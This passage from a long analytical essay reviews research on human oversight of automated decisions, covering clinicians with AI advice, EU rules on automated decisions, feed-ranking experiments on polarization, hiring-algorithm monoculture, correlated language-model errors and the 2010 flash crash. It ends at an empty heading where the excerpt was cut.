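Language models raise the problem in a new form because they give reasons and cite sources along with an answer. The first well-known trials used GPT-4, which is now an old model. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage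 points higher than the physicians without it. Like the radiologists, these physicians had access to good advice but benefited little from it.

More recent results are better for physicians and AI working together. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians using the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

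In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

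Physicians switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they were right and the model was wrong. The same people, using the same tool, therefore rejected correct advice and gave up correct answers, each in more than a third of the relevant cases.

Physicians resisted the wrong answer in 92% of cases (23 of 25) when they thought none of the citations supported it, but in only about 35% (8 of 23) when at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. Still, we would tell a careful reviewer to check sources, and the physicians here went wrong most often when they found apparent support in them.

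Other recent studies find milder effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology specialists estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. That figure is hard to compare with the one from dermatology, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

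*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some real patients talked to a chatbot before they saw a specialist. If the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes might have differed between patients who had used it and those who hadn't, but the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart from the notes. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done if the chatbot had made a persuasive mistake.

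Reviewing AI output is often more tedious than practising medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably. A caseworker with a queue of flagged claims has much more in common with these people than with a dermatologist answering 16 questions for a study.

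### Why neither prediction fits

People often ignore good advice and accept bad advice. In the courts, judges rejected between a fifth and half of recommendations, so they weren't simply approving whatever the system recommended. But many overrides don't improve the decision, so the ability to overrule a system doesn't by itself show that people remain in control.

One explanation for both failures is that people usually can't tell which recommendations are wrong, so they rely on other signals, such as a citation, the memory of last week's violent case, an approaching election or the number of clicks it takes to disagree. Some of these signals lead them to trust the system too much, others too little. People's judgement can improve decisions when they have information the system lacks and know how to use it, as the best judges and the radiologists with patient histories did.

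The evidence weakens the claim that people check a system less the longer they use it, which is one step in the argument for joint loss of control. Virginia's judges appeared to use their score less over the years. But this is only limited reassurance about other workplaces, because judges have high status, considerable independence and a long tradition of deciding for themselves. Most people who work with a risk model or a ranking have none of these, and some may also lose the skill to judge a case without one.

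Another limitation is that in all of the studies, somebody looked at every case. But a benefits agency's risk model determines which files a caseworker opens, and the recruiter in the example stopped reading before he reached the woman's CV. Nobody can override a decision about a case they never see, so a count of overrides would miss this kind of influence.

### A task that people cannot do

Many governments respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that they can do more harm than good.

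Green begins with evidence, similar to that from the courts, that people are bad at judging the quality of algorithmic advice and that neither explanations nor instructions to use discretion reliably fix this. Policies that depend on human oversight therefore depend on a safeguard that mostly doesn't work. Green argues that these policies also make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency could not defend letting a crude model cut off benefits by itself, but it can defend using the same model if a caseworker makes the final decision. When the decision is wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the caseworker, who had formal authority but perhaps only four minutes to decide and no explanation of the model's advice.

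Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before adopting a system, it would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan.

The best reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants because they thought youth made people less blameworthy, which a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure. A reviewer can also listen to someone whose circumstances fit no category on the form, and give reasons that the person can challenge. Without reviewers, that person would have nobody to persuade. Most reviewers do badly under present conditions, but they might do better with more time, better information and protection from blame.

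This reply gives convincing reasons to keep people involved, but it does not justify a rule that merely requires a person to be present, and it is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. Such evidence can be gathered. Dane County tested its score by using the last digit of the case number to decide whether to show it, and a benefits agency could just as easily hide the risk model's rating on a random half of its files.

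### What European law requires

The EU's current data-protection law, the GDPR, keeps the restriction on fully automated decisions that Danaher discussed. An organisation might hope to avoid it by having an employee sign off whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-rating agency SCHUFA.

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a credit score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such a decision is lawful only under exceptions such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the rule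 on automated decisions might have protected nobody, because the lender could say that its decision wasn't fully automated and SCHUFA could say that its automated score wasn't a decision.

The judgment matters here because it rests on what people do rather than on their formal authority. Whether a lender draws strongly on a score is a question of fact, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Records of overrides could therefore become legal evidence. A bank might also be tempted to have its staff reverse a few refusals to show that they think for themselves, but Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that such reversals may help nobody.

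Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits, so the article would probably apply to three of the five systems in the woman's week. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

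These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses like these, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 addresses the right problem but may rely too much on awareness and explanation. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many of a system's errors its overseers must catch. An agency could train its caseworkers, let them reverse any flag, and still not know whether they reverse the right ones.

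The EU's directive on platform work is more specific about what happens after a decision. It covers people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, and they may not punish the staff who oversee these systems for overriding them.

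The deadline addresses corrections that arrive too late, and the protection for staff addresses one of the pressures that distort overrides. But a person who must approve every suspension can still approve them all, so the two-yearly evaluations will be of little use unless they test whether reviewers catch mistakes. The directive also covers only platform work. The woman in the example would have these rights only if she got her warehouse shifts through a platform, and they would not help her with the bank, the landlord or the benefits agency.

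## Do feeds and recommendation systems steer what people believe and choose?

Researchers have studied the influence of feeds by changing what thousands of people see in them and then asking those people what they think about parties, policies and wars. Counting overrides doesn't work for feeds, because someone reading the news on her phone gets no recommendation she could reject.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

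To rank a feed, a system first gathers posts it could show a user, from accounts she follows and often from accounts she doesn't. For each post, it predicts how likely she is to react in various ways, such as liking it or replying to it, based on her past behaviour and that of similar users. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has set, adds the results to get a score for the post, and puts the highest-scoring posts first. It then uses what she does next to make later predictions.

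Suppose a small platform counts only likes and replies:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

A like has a weight of 1. The platform has three posts to show, and the numbers are invented:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's baby photo | 20% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
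| A newspaper report on the council's budget | 12% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| A post calling the councillors thieves | 5% | 8% | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The managers want more conversation between neighbours, so they raise the weight of a reply from 1 to 5. This moves the angry post from last place to first and the newspaper report to the bottom, although nobody at the company decided to show people more anger or less news.

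Now suppose a user replies that the accusation is false. The system records a reply, and its estimate of her chance of replying to similar posts rises from 8% to 12%. This raises the score of those posts to 0.65, so objecting to one post leads her to see more like it. Councillors who notice which posts spread may start writing angrier ones. Experiments can test whether real feeds change people's opinions in this way.

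### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known experiment took place around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. A control group kept the usual ranking.

The people with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarization, the hostility that supporters of one party feel towards the other. The trial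 was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of the range past roughly one person in a hundred.

Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run the study. According to NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. But Meta controlled the ranking the control group saw and changed it during the experiment.

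In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed than in the chronological one. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Much of the difference between the two feeds may therefore have come from temporary measures. This comparison is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and cover periods that only partly overlap.

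This criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects users from misinformation. Its implications for the finding on attitudes are less clear, because leaving a worse feed might have affected people more, or might still have had no effect.

The emergency changes are also evidence that the company running a feed controls it, since Meta could change what an enormous number of people saw in a matter of weeks. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the changes took effect or what each one did.

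### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people leave a ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both leaving and joining one. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed, which included posts from accounts they didn't follow, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers worked without X's help and paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study.

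Within that quarter, people who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several current questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Across all the questions about policy and current events, the average shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change in the sample as a whole.

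Switching the ranking off changed none of these attitudes. The pattern is clearest for opinions of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 40.9% of those who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of him, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed. Among people who began on the ranked feed, 40.2% of those who switched to the chronological feed had a negative view of him, compared with 41.0% of those who stayed. This second group was about three times as large, so a small sample does not explain why leaving the ranked feed had no visible effect.

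The ranked feed seems to have already shifted the second group's views, and leaving it did not shift them back. But nobody measured their opinions before they first used the ranked feed. The two groups also differed from the start, with users who had chosen the chronological feed being slightly older and more likely to have degrees. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences but could not rule out others, such as a stronger wish to control what one reads.

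The researchers found a likely mechanism. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the ranked one, while the share from political activists was 21.5% in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the ranked one. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and once they did, they would still see their posts after returning to a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these people's chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

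Twitter's conservative tilt seems to predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports a long-running experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the company's ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The experiment measured reach, not whether anyone changed their mind. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit in which participants spent a week on each feed, found that ranking reduced the amount of news people saw. However, the remaining news may have been more moderate, and participants' attitudes were harder to shift than their behaviour.

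### Moving hostile posts up and down

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one reorders every kind of post at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved only one kind. They built a browser extension that rearranged X's ranked feed before the user saw it. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension then moved posts up or down if they expressed at least four of these attitudes.

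*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a preprint, describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. The researchers left the feed unchanged for the first three days. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the real effects could be much smaller, but it is reassuring that they go in opposite directions. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, although the researchers could not detect this in the final survey.

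In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested similar changes for longer and on more platforms. Over six months around the same election, their extension altered the feeds of participants who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts likely to interest both groups. The fifth added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

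On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues calculate that this would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. Of the five alternatives, only the one that moved outrage down and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually. Support for partisan violence and empathy towards the other side didn't change. People who saw the extra news did not know measurably more about current events.

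Three of the study's ten main outcomes changed. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if nothing has changed. The polarization result would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more believable because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect in a different set of people.

The changes had little effect on how much time people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the extension added news or challenged stereotypes. Still, these results weaken the idea that a company must give up most of its business to make its feed less divisive.

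### Why the experiments disagree

The two trials may disagree partly because of limited precision. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, which is slightly smaller than Guess and colleagues could reliably detect. The true effects could therefore be nearly the same, even though one trial reported a small effect and the other reported none.

The studies also changed the feeds in very different ways. Gauthier and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues both studied affective polarization on X, but only Piccardi and colleagues found a change. Their extension cut people's exposure to hostile posts by about 91%, whereas a chronological feed still shows users every hostile post from the accounts they follow. The extension therefore gives better evidence about whether hostile posts make people more hostile, while comparing X's ranked feed with a chronological one gives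 better evidence about how X's ranking affects its users.

A study's findings also depend on which outcomes it measures. Many people decide which party they dislike early in life, and seven weeks of different posts may not change that. An opinion about a recent criminal investigation is probably easier to change. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about parties, they would have reported that X's ranking had no political effect in either direction.

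Guess and colleagues studied people who were leaving a ranked feed, so they could not have found the effect of switching one on. Neither their study, which covered Facebook and Instagram in 2020, nor the other, which covered X three years later, found that switching the ranking off changed political attitudes. Joining a ranked feed seems to have shifted opinions on X, but we don't yet know whether it would on Facebook, where the posts and the owner's aims are different. A platform can also change its ranking at any time without telling researchers, so even an exact repeat of an old experiment might test a different system.

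### When everyone's feed changes at once

All these trials measure the difference between groups of people who live in the same society, so they miss whatever the ranking does to both groups. Suppose the extension gives a woman a calmer feed but leaves her brother's alone. He still tells her about the posts that made him furious. She also hears the same politicians as the control group, and they still write posts to suit the ordinary ranking.

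Stray and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the effect on a whole society to be larger. They argue that less polarized users would share less divisive material, and that journalists and politicians might become more constructive if the ranking rewarded it. A larger effect is plausible, but their experiment could not measure it. But propagandists could also adapt, by learning to write posts that a classifier mislabels as compassionate.

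*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) used a simulation to study what individual trials miss. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The model first estimates which politicians and news outlets each user sees, based on how often those accounts post and what similar users have retweeted. It then estimates the chance that the user retweets what she sees. Because these steps are separate, the researchers could change the ranking without changing people's habits, or the reverse.

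In a simulation, giving every user a chronological feed reduced segregation in every month of the data. Segregation means that politicians and outlets form groups that share many followers within each group but few across groups. Two other interventions, teaching people in advance to recognise misinformation and reminding them to think about accuracy, hardly affected it. Because segregation is a property of the whole network, a trial that surveys individuals could find no change in anyone's attitudes even if the debate around them had become more or less segregated.

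The model's monthly figures for segregation correlate at only 0.61 with those from the real debate and are mostly too high. One likely reason is that users in the model can retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before. The model also takes the politicians' posts as given, so it leaves out the same adaptation that the field trials miss. Less segregation does not necessarily mean that anyone's opinions have changed.

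The field trials were also short. The longest one that surveyed people's attitudes lasted six months, but Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and some adults have used ranked feeds since they were teenagers. Small effects might add up over ten years, or they might fade. Piccardi and colleagues found no lasting effect on anger, but people in the X experiment kept getting posts from the accounts they had begun to follow.

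These gaps do not rule out large effects, but they are not evidence of them. Affective polarization has been rising in the United States for about four decades, longer than ranked feeds have existed, so feeds cannot fully explain it.

### Changing an opinion and losing the ability to revise it

The experiments give good evidence that ranking changes what people see, sometimes whom they follow, and to a modest extent what they think. Being in control includes being able to set and change goals, so a feed would undermine control if people could no longer work out what they wanted or reconsider it. A changed opinion is not enough to show this, since a newspaper or a persuasive friend can change someone's opinion too.

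None of these trials directly measured how well people could weigh evidence against their beliefs. They recorded only what people believed after several days or months. A more direct test would give people from both feeds the same strong new information on a subject and compare their responses. Without such a test, we can't tell whether users of X's ranked feed had become less able to reconsider their views on Ukraine or had simply read different arguments about it.

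The lasting effect on X is similarly hard to interpret. People who keep following conservative activists may enjoy their posts, and they can unfollow them in seconds. But they may not realise how much the ranking influenced their choice. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience. People who don't notice an influence have little reason to correct for it, even if they can.

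The results so far do not suggest that feeds have left most users unable to think for themselves. The political shifts were a few percentage points, and party loyalty stayed the same. A quarter of the participants on X had already chosen a chronological feed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Such an option gives people control over what they see next, but the X experiment suggests that it may do little to reverse what the old ranking has already changed.

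A society could also struggle to settle disagreements even if each of its members can change her mind. For example, supporters of different parties in a town may struggle to agree on what the problem is with the council's budget if they never hear the same facts. The simulation by Pisani and colleagues suggests that ranking can separate audiences in this way, but it does not show that Italians had lost the ability to settle their disagreements.

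## Do separate systems end up acting together?

The claim that narrow systems jointly take control is about systems with different owners, such as the bank's credit model and the landlord's pricing software. It doesn't cover a feed, whose single owner can change its ranking at will. The effects of separately owned systems might combine because the systems share a supplier, data or an underlying model, and so make the same mistakes. The systems may also react to one another, as the two repricing systems on Amazon did. Or they may learn the same behaviour without any contact, because it benefits all their owners.

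Not all of this amounts to steering. Separate systems steer jointly if they push an outcome in a consistent direction and restore it after a disturbance, as a thermostat does when it moves a room's temperature towards 20 degrees and brings it back after somebody opens a window. This standard fits the control loop that Chin and colleagues describe. A combination that doesn't meet the standard may still be harmful.

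### One applicant, five employers

Suppose a qualified woman applies to five employers, and each wrongly rejects qualified applicants with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject her is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same system, one error shuts her out everywhere, so the probability is 0.2, or one in five. Among 100,000 such applicants, independent errors would exclude 32 people and a shared system would exclude 20,000. Yet no employer has become less accurate. The average applicant still gets one wrong rejection from five applications, but the rejections now fall on the same people.

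Even partial sharing can cause this. Suppose the employers judge her separately nine times out of ten, and one time in ten they all rely on the same test, which is wrong as often as each employer is. The probability that all five reject her is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 0.02. That is about a tenth of the figure for a fully shared system, but more than 60 times the figure for independent errors.

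Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, explain why this pattern matters morally. They argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral concern when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, exclude a person from a broad range of opportunities. They do not consider an arbitrary decision a moral concern in itself. If one recruiter rejects a CV for a silly reason, the applicant can try elsewhere.

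### A better algorithm and worse hires

A shared hiring algorithm may not find employers better staff, a benefit that might have led them to accept some unlucky exclusions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator.

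They prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, even though the two hires together would be better if both firms used their own evaluators. The first condition is that an evaluator's favourite is, on average, better than its second choice in cases where the other firm has hired someone else. This matters because, if both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second must take that ranking's second choice, whereas an independent evaluator might have had a different favourite who was still available.

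The other condition is that a firm does worse if its rival chooses well. A firm that adopts the algorithm becomes more likely to take the best candidate before its rival can, and it has no reason to consider the harm to the rival. If both firms used a perfect algorithm, they would get the two best candidates, so the problem arises only when the algorithm is better than the evaluators but not by enough.

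This result supports the claims, in the argument for joint loss of control, that each adoption makes sense and that nobody chooses the combined effect. But it doesn't show that the loss of welfare is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on that loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture in that model does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

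### Does a shared system leave more people without work?

The five employers still have jobs to fill after they reject the woman, so they hire other people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) base their main objection on this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. Even when firms do share one, a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by the others. If she was the first firm's second choice, the next firm with the same ranking will hire her, because the top candidate has already been hired.

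Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates and two jobs. A shared algorithm can rank three people in six ways, and any given person misses out in two of them. Two separate algorithms give 36 pairs of rankings, and the same person misses out in 12. If every ranking is equally likely, her risk is one in three either way. They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm wastes information that several would have provided and tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over promising but uncertain ones. Firms could avoid some of this by combining many algorithms into one, but it is unclear whether that is practical.

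Their argument is convincing for a fixed number of jobs, so the 20,000 excluded applicants in the illustration are not 20,000 extra unemployed people. It applies less well to credit and benefits, because a bank that turns down a borrower need not lend to someone else, and the benefits agency has no quota of families to pay. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm takes everyone above a fixed score, a shared algorithm does exclude more people. The three-candidate calculation also covers only one round of hiring. If the shared algorithm stays the same, the woman may lose again next year for the same reason, while separate algorithms would give her several different chances each time.

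### How often systems fail the same people

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined whether commercial AI systems fail on the same inputs. It used eleven datasets to test three systems on each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text. In one dataset of spoken digits, the systems got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. Joint failure was more common than independence predicts in all eleven datasets.

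Improving one system did little for the people whom every system failed. Cases that every system got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. For example, when Amazon improved its analysis of one set of reviews, none of the 303 errors it corrected involved a text that both competitors had also got wrong.

Some joint failures may come from hard cases, such as a muffled recording. Toups and colleagues deliberately don't adjust for difficulty, because what is hard for software may be easy for people, and they had no trouble labelling the examples they examined. They also compared dermatologists with diagnostic models and found that the doctors' outcomes were more alike than the models'. People with similar training make similar mistakes too, so replacing them with software does not always increase the overlap.

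The best evidence from real decisions is about hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications that one supplier, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like that employer's current staff. It kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them if the person applied to another of its clients in that time.

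Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants whom every firm ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. The datasets differ in other ways, since the earlier experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted employers' replies, but the contrast is what we would expect if using the same supplier links the decisions.

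Another explanation is that people who keep getting rejected also keep applying, so applicants with ten applications may be unusually weak. Bommasani and colleagues partly addressed this with a simulation in which pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant passed at least 52. But if they applied only for the kinds of positions that similar applicants chose, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Sharing a supplier therefore made the job search longer for some people, but it did not shut anyone in the sample out of every job.

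No single employer could have discovered this from its own records, because they don't include the applicant's other nine rejections. The supplier can see all ten, and in this case it gave outside researchers access to the data.

### Different suppliers, similar answers

Bommasani and colleagues also report that in May 2023 over 60% of the hundred largest US companies, and eight of the ten largest federal agencies, used the hiring supplier HireVue. Three companies supply an estimated 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy. These figures are good evidence of concentration among suppliers, but customers of one supplier do not necessarily share a model. Only 42 of the several hundred pymetrics models screened applicants at more than one company.

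Having many suppliers is not much protection either, at least with language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

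Kim and colleagues had language models rank CVs for simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the 20 firms used randomly chosen language models, around 20% got none. That figure overstates what real applicants would face, because some of those applicants were probably unsuitable and all the firms were advertising the same job. When each firm had a single vacancy, sharing a model helped some applicants. Those who found work got jobs they liked better, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. People the model ranked low were worse off. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used one model.

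To find the origin of these shared judgements, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models from different companies on invented job applications, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants with relevant skills, so some of their growing agreement was reasonable. But it also raised the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected, from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because eight of the ten models had become less favourable to older applicants. The models were fairly small and their choices were simulated, so the percentages don't describe any actual labour market.

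Shared errors also weaken human supervision. If a second language model checks the first, caseworkers may be too reassured when the two agree, as the radiologists were when an AI system agreed with them. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that models with a common training background may make the same mistakes.

These shared errors are not joint steering, because nothing restores them once someone corrects them. The bias against older applicants does have a direction, but each developer could try to remove it, and the other nine models would not become more biased in response. A person whom every system rejects may still lose control in practice, because she can't find the shared cause or apply somewhere that doesn't have it.

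### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Systems that share no parts can affect each other through a market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, describes how this happened.

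At 2:32 p.m. a large investor, which Mother Jones (2010) named as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of future that follows the S&P 500 index. It used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the investor could have given the sale to a broker or managed it personally.

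The rule was sensible if high volume meant that many people wanted to buy, but that afternoon it did not. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts but did not want to hold them for long, so they soon began to sell, mostly to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew as the price fell.

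At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, which gave selling pressure time to ease and buyers time to return, and the price began to recover. Some individual shares, however, had almost no serious offers, because many firms' systems had paused automatically in response to the strange price movements. A few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from pre-crash levels.

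*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the available trades ahead of slower participants. The study used records of every regular E-mini transaction that day and sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six types. The later published version reports that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Behaviour that was profitable on an ordinary day therefore helped to make the crash worse.

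The 2010 flash crash is good evidence that separate narrow systems can produce a result that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can react. Prices kept falling for a few minutes, but the systems were not acting to keep them low, and a five-second pause in trading was enough to stop the fall. The crash was therefore a failure of coordination, not an example of systems working together toward an outcome.

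### Giving people time to react

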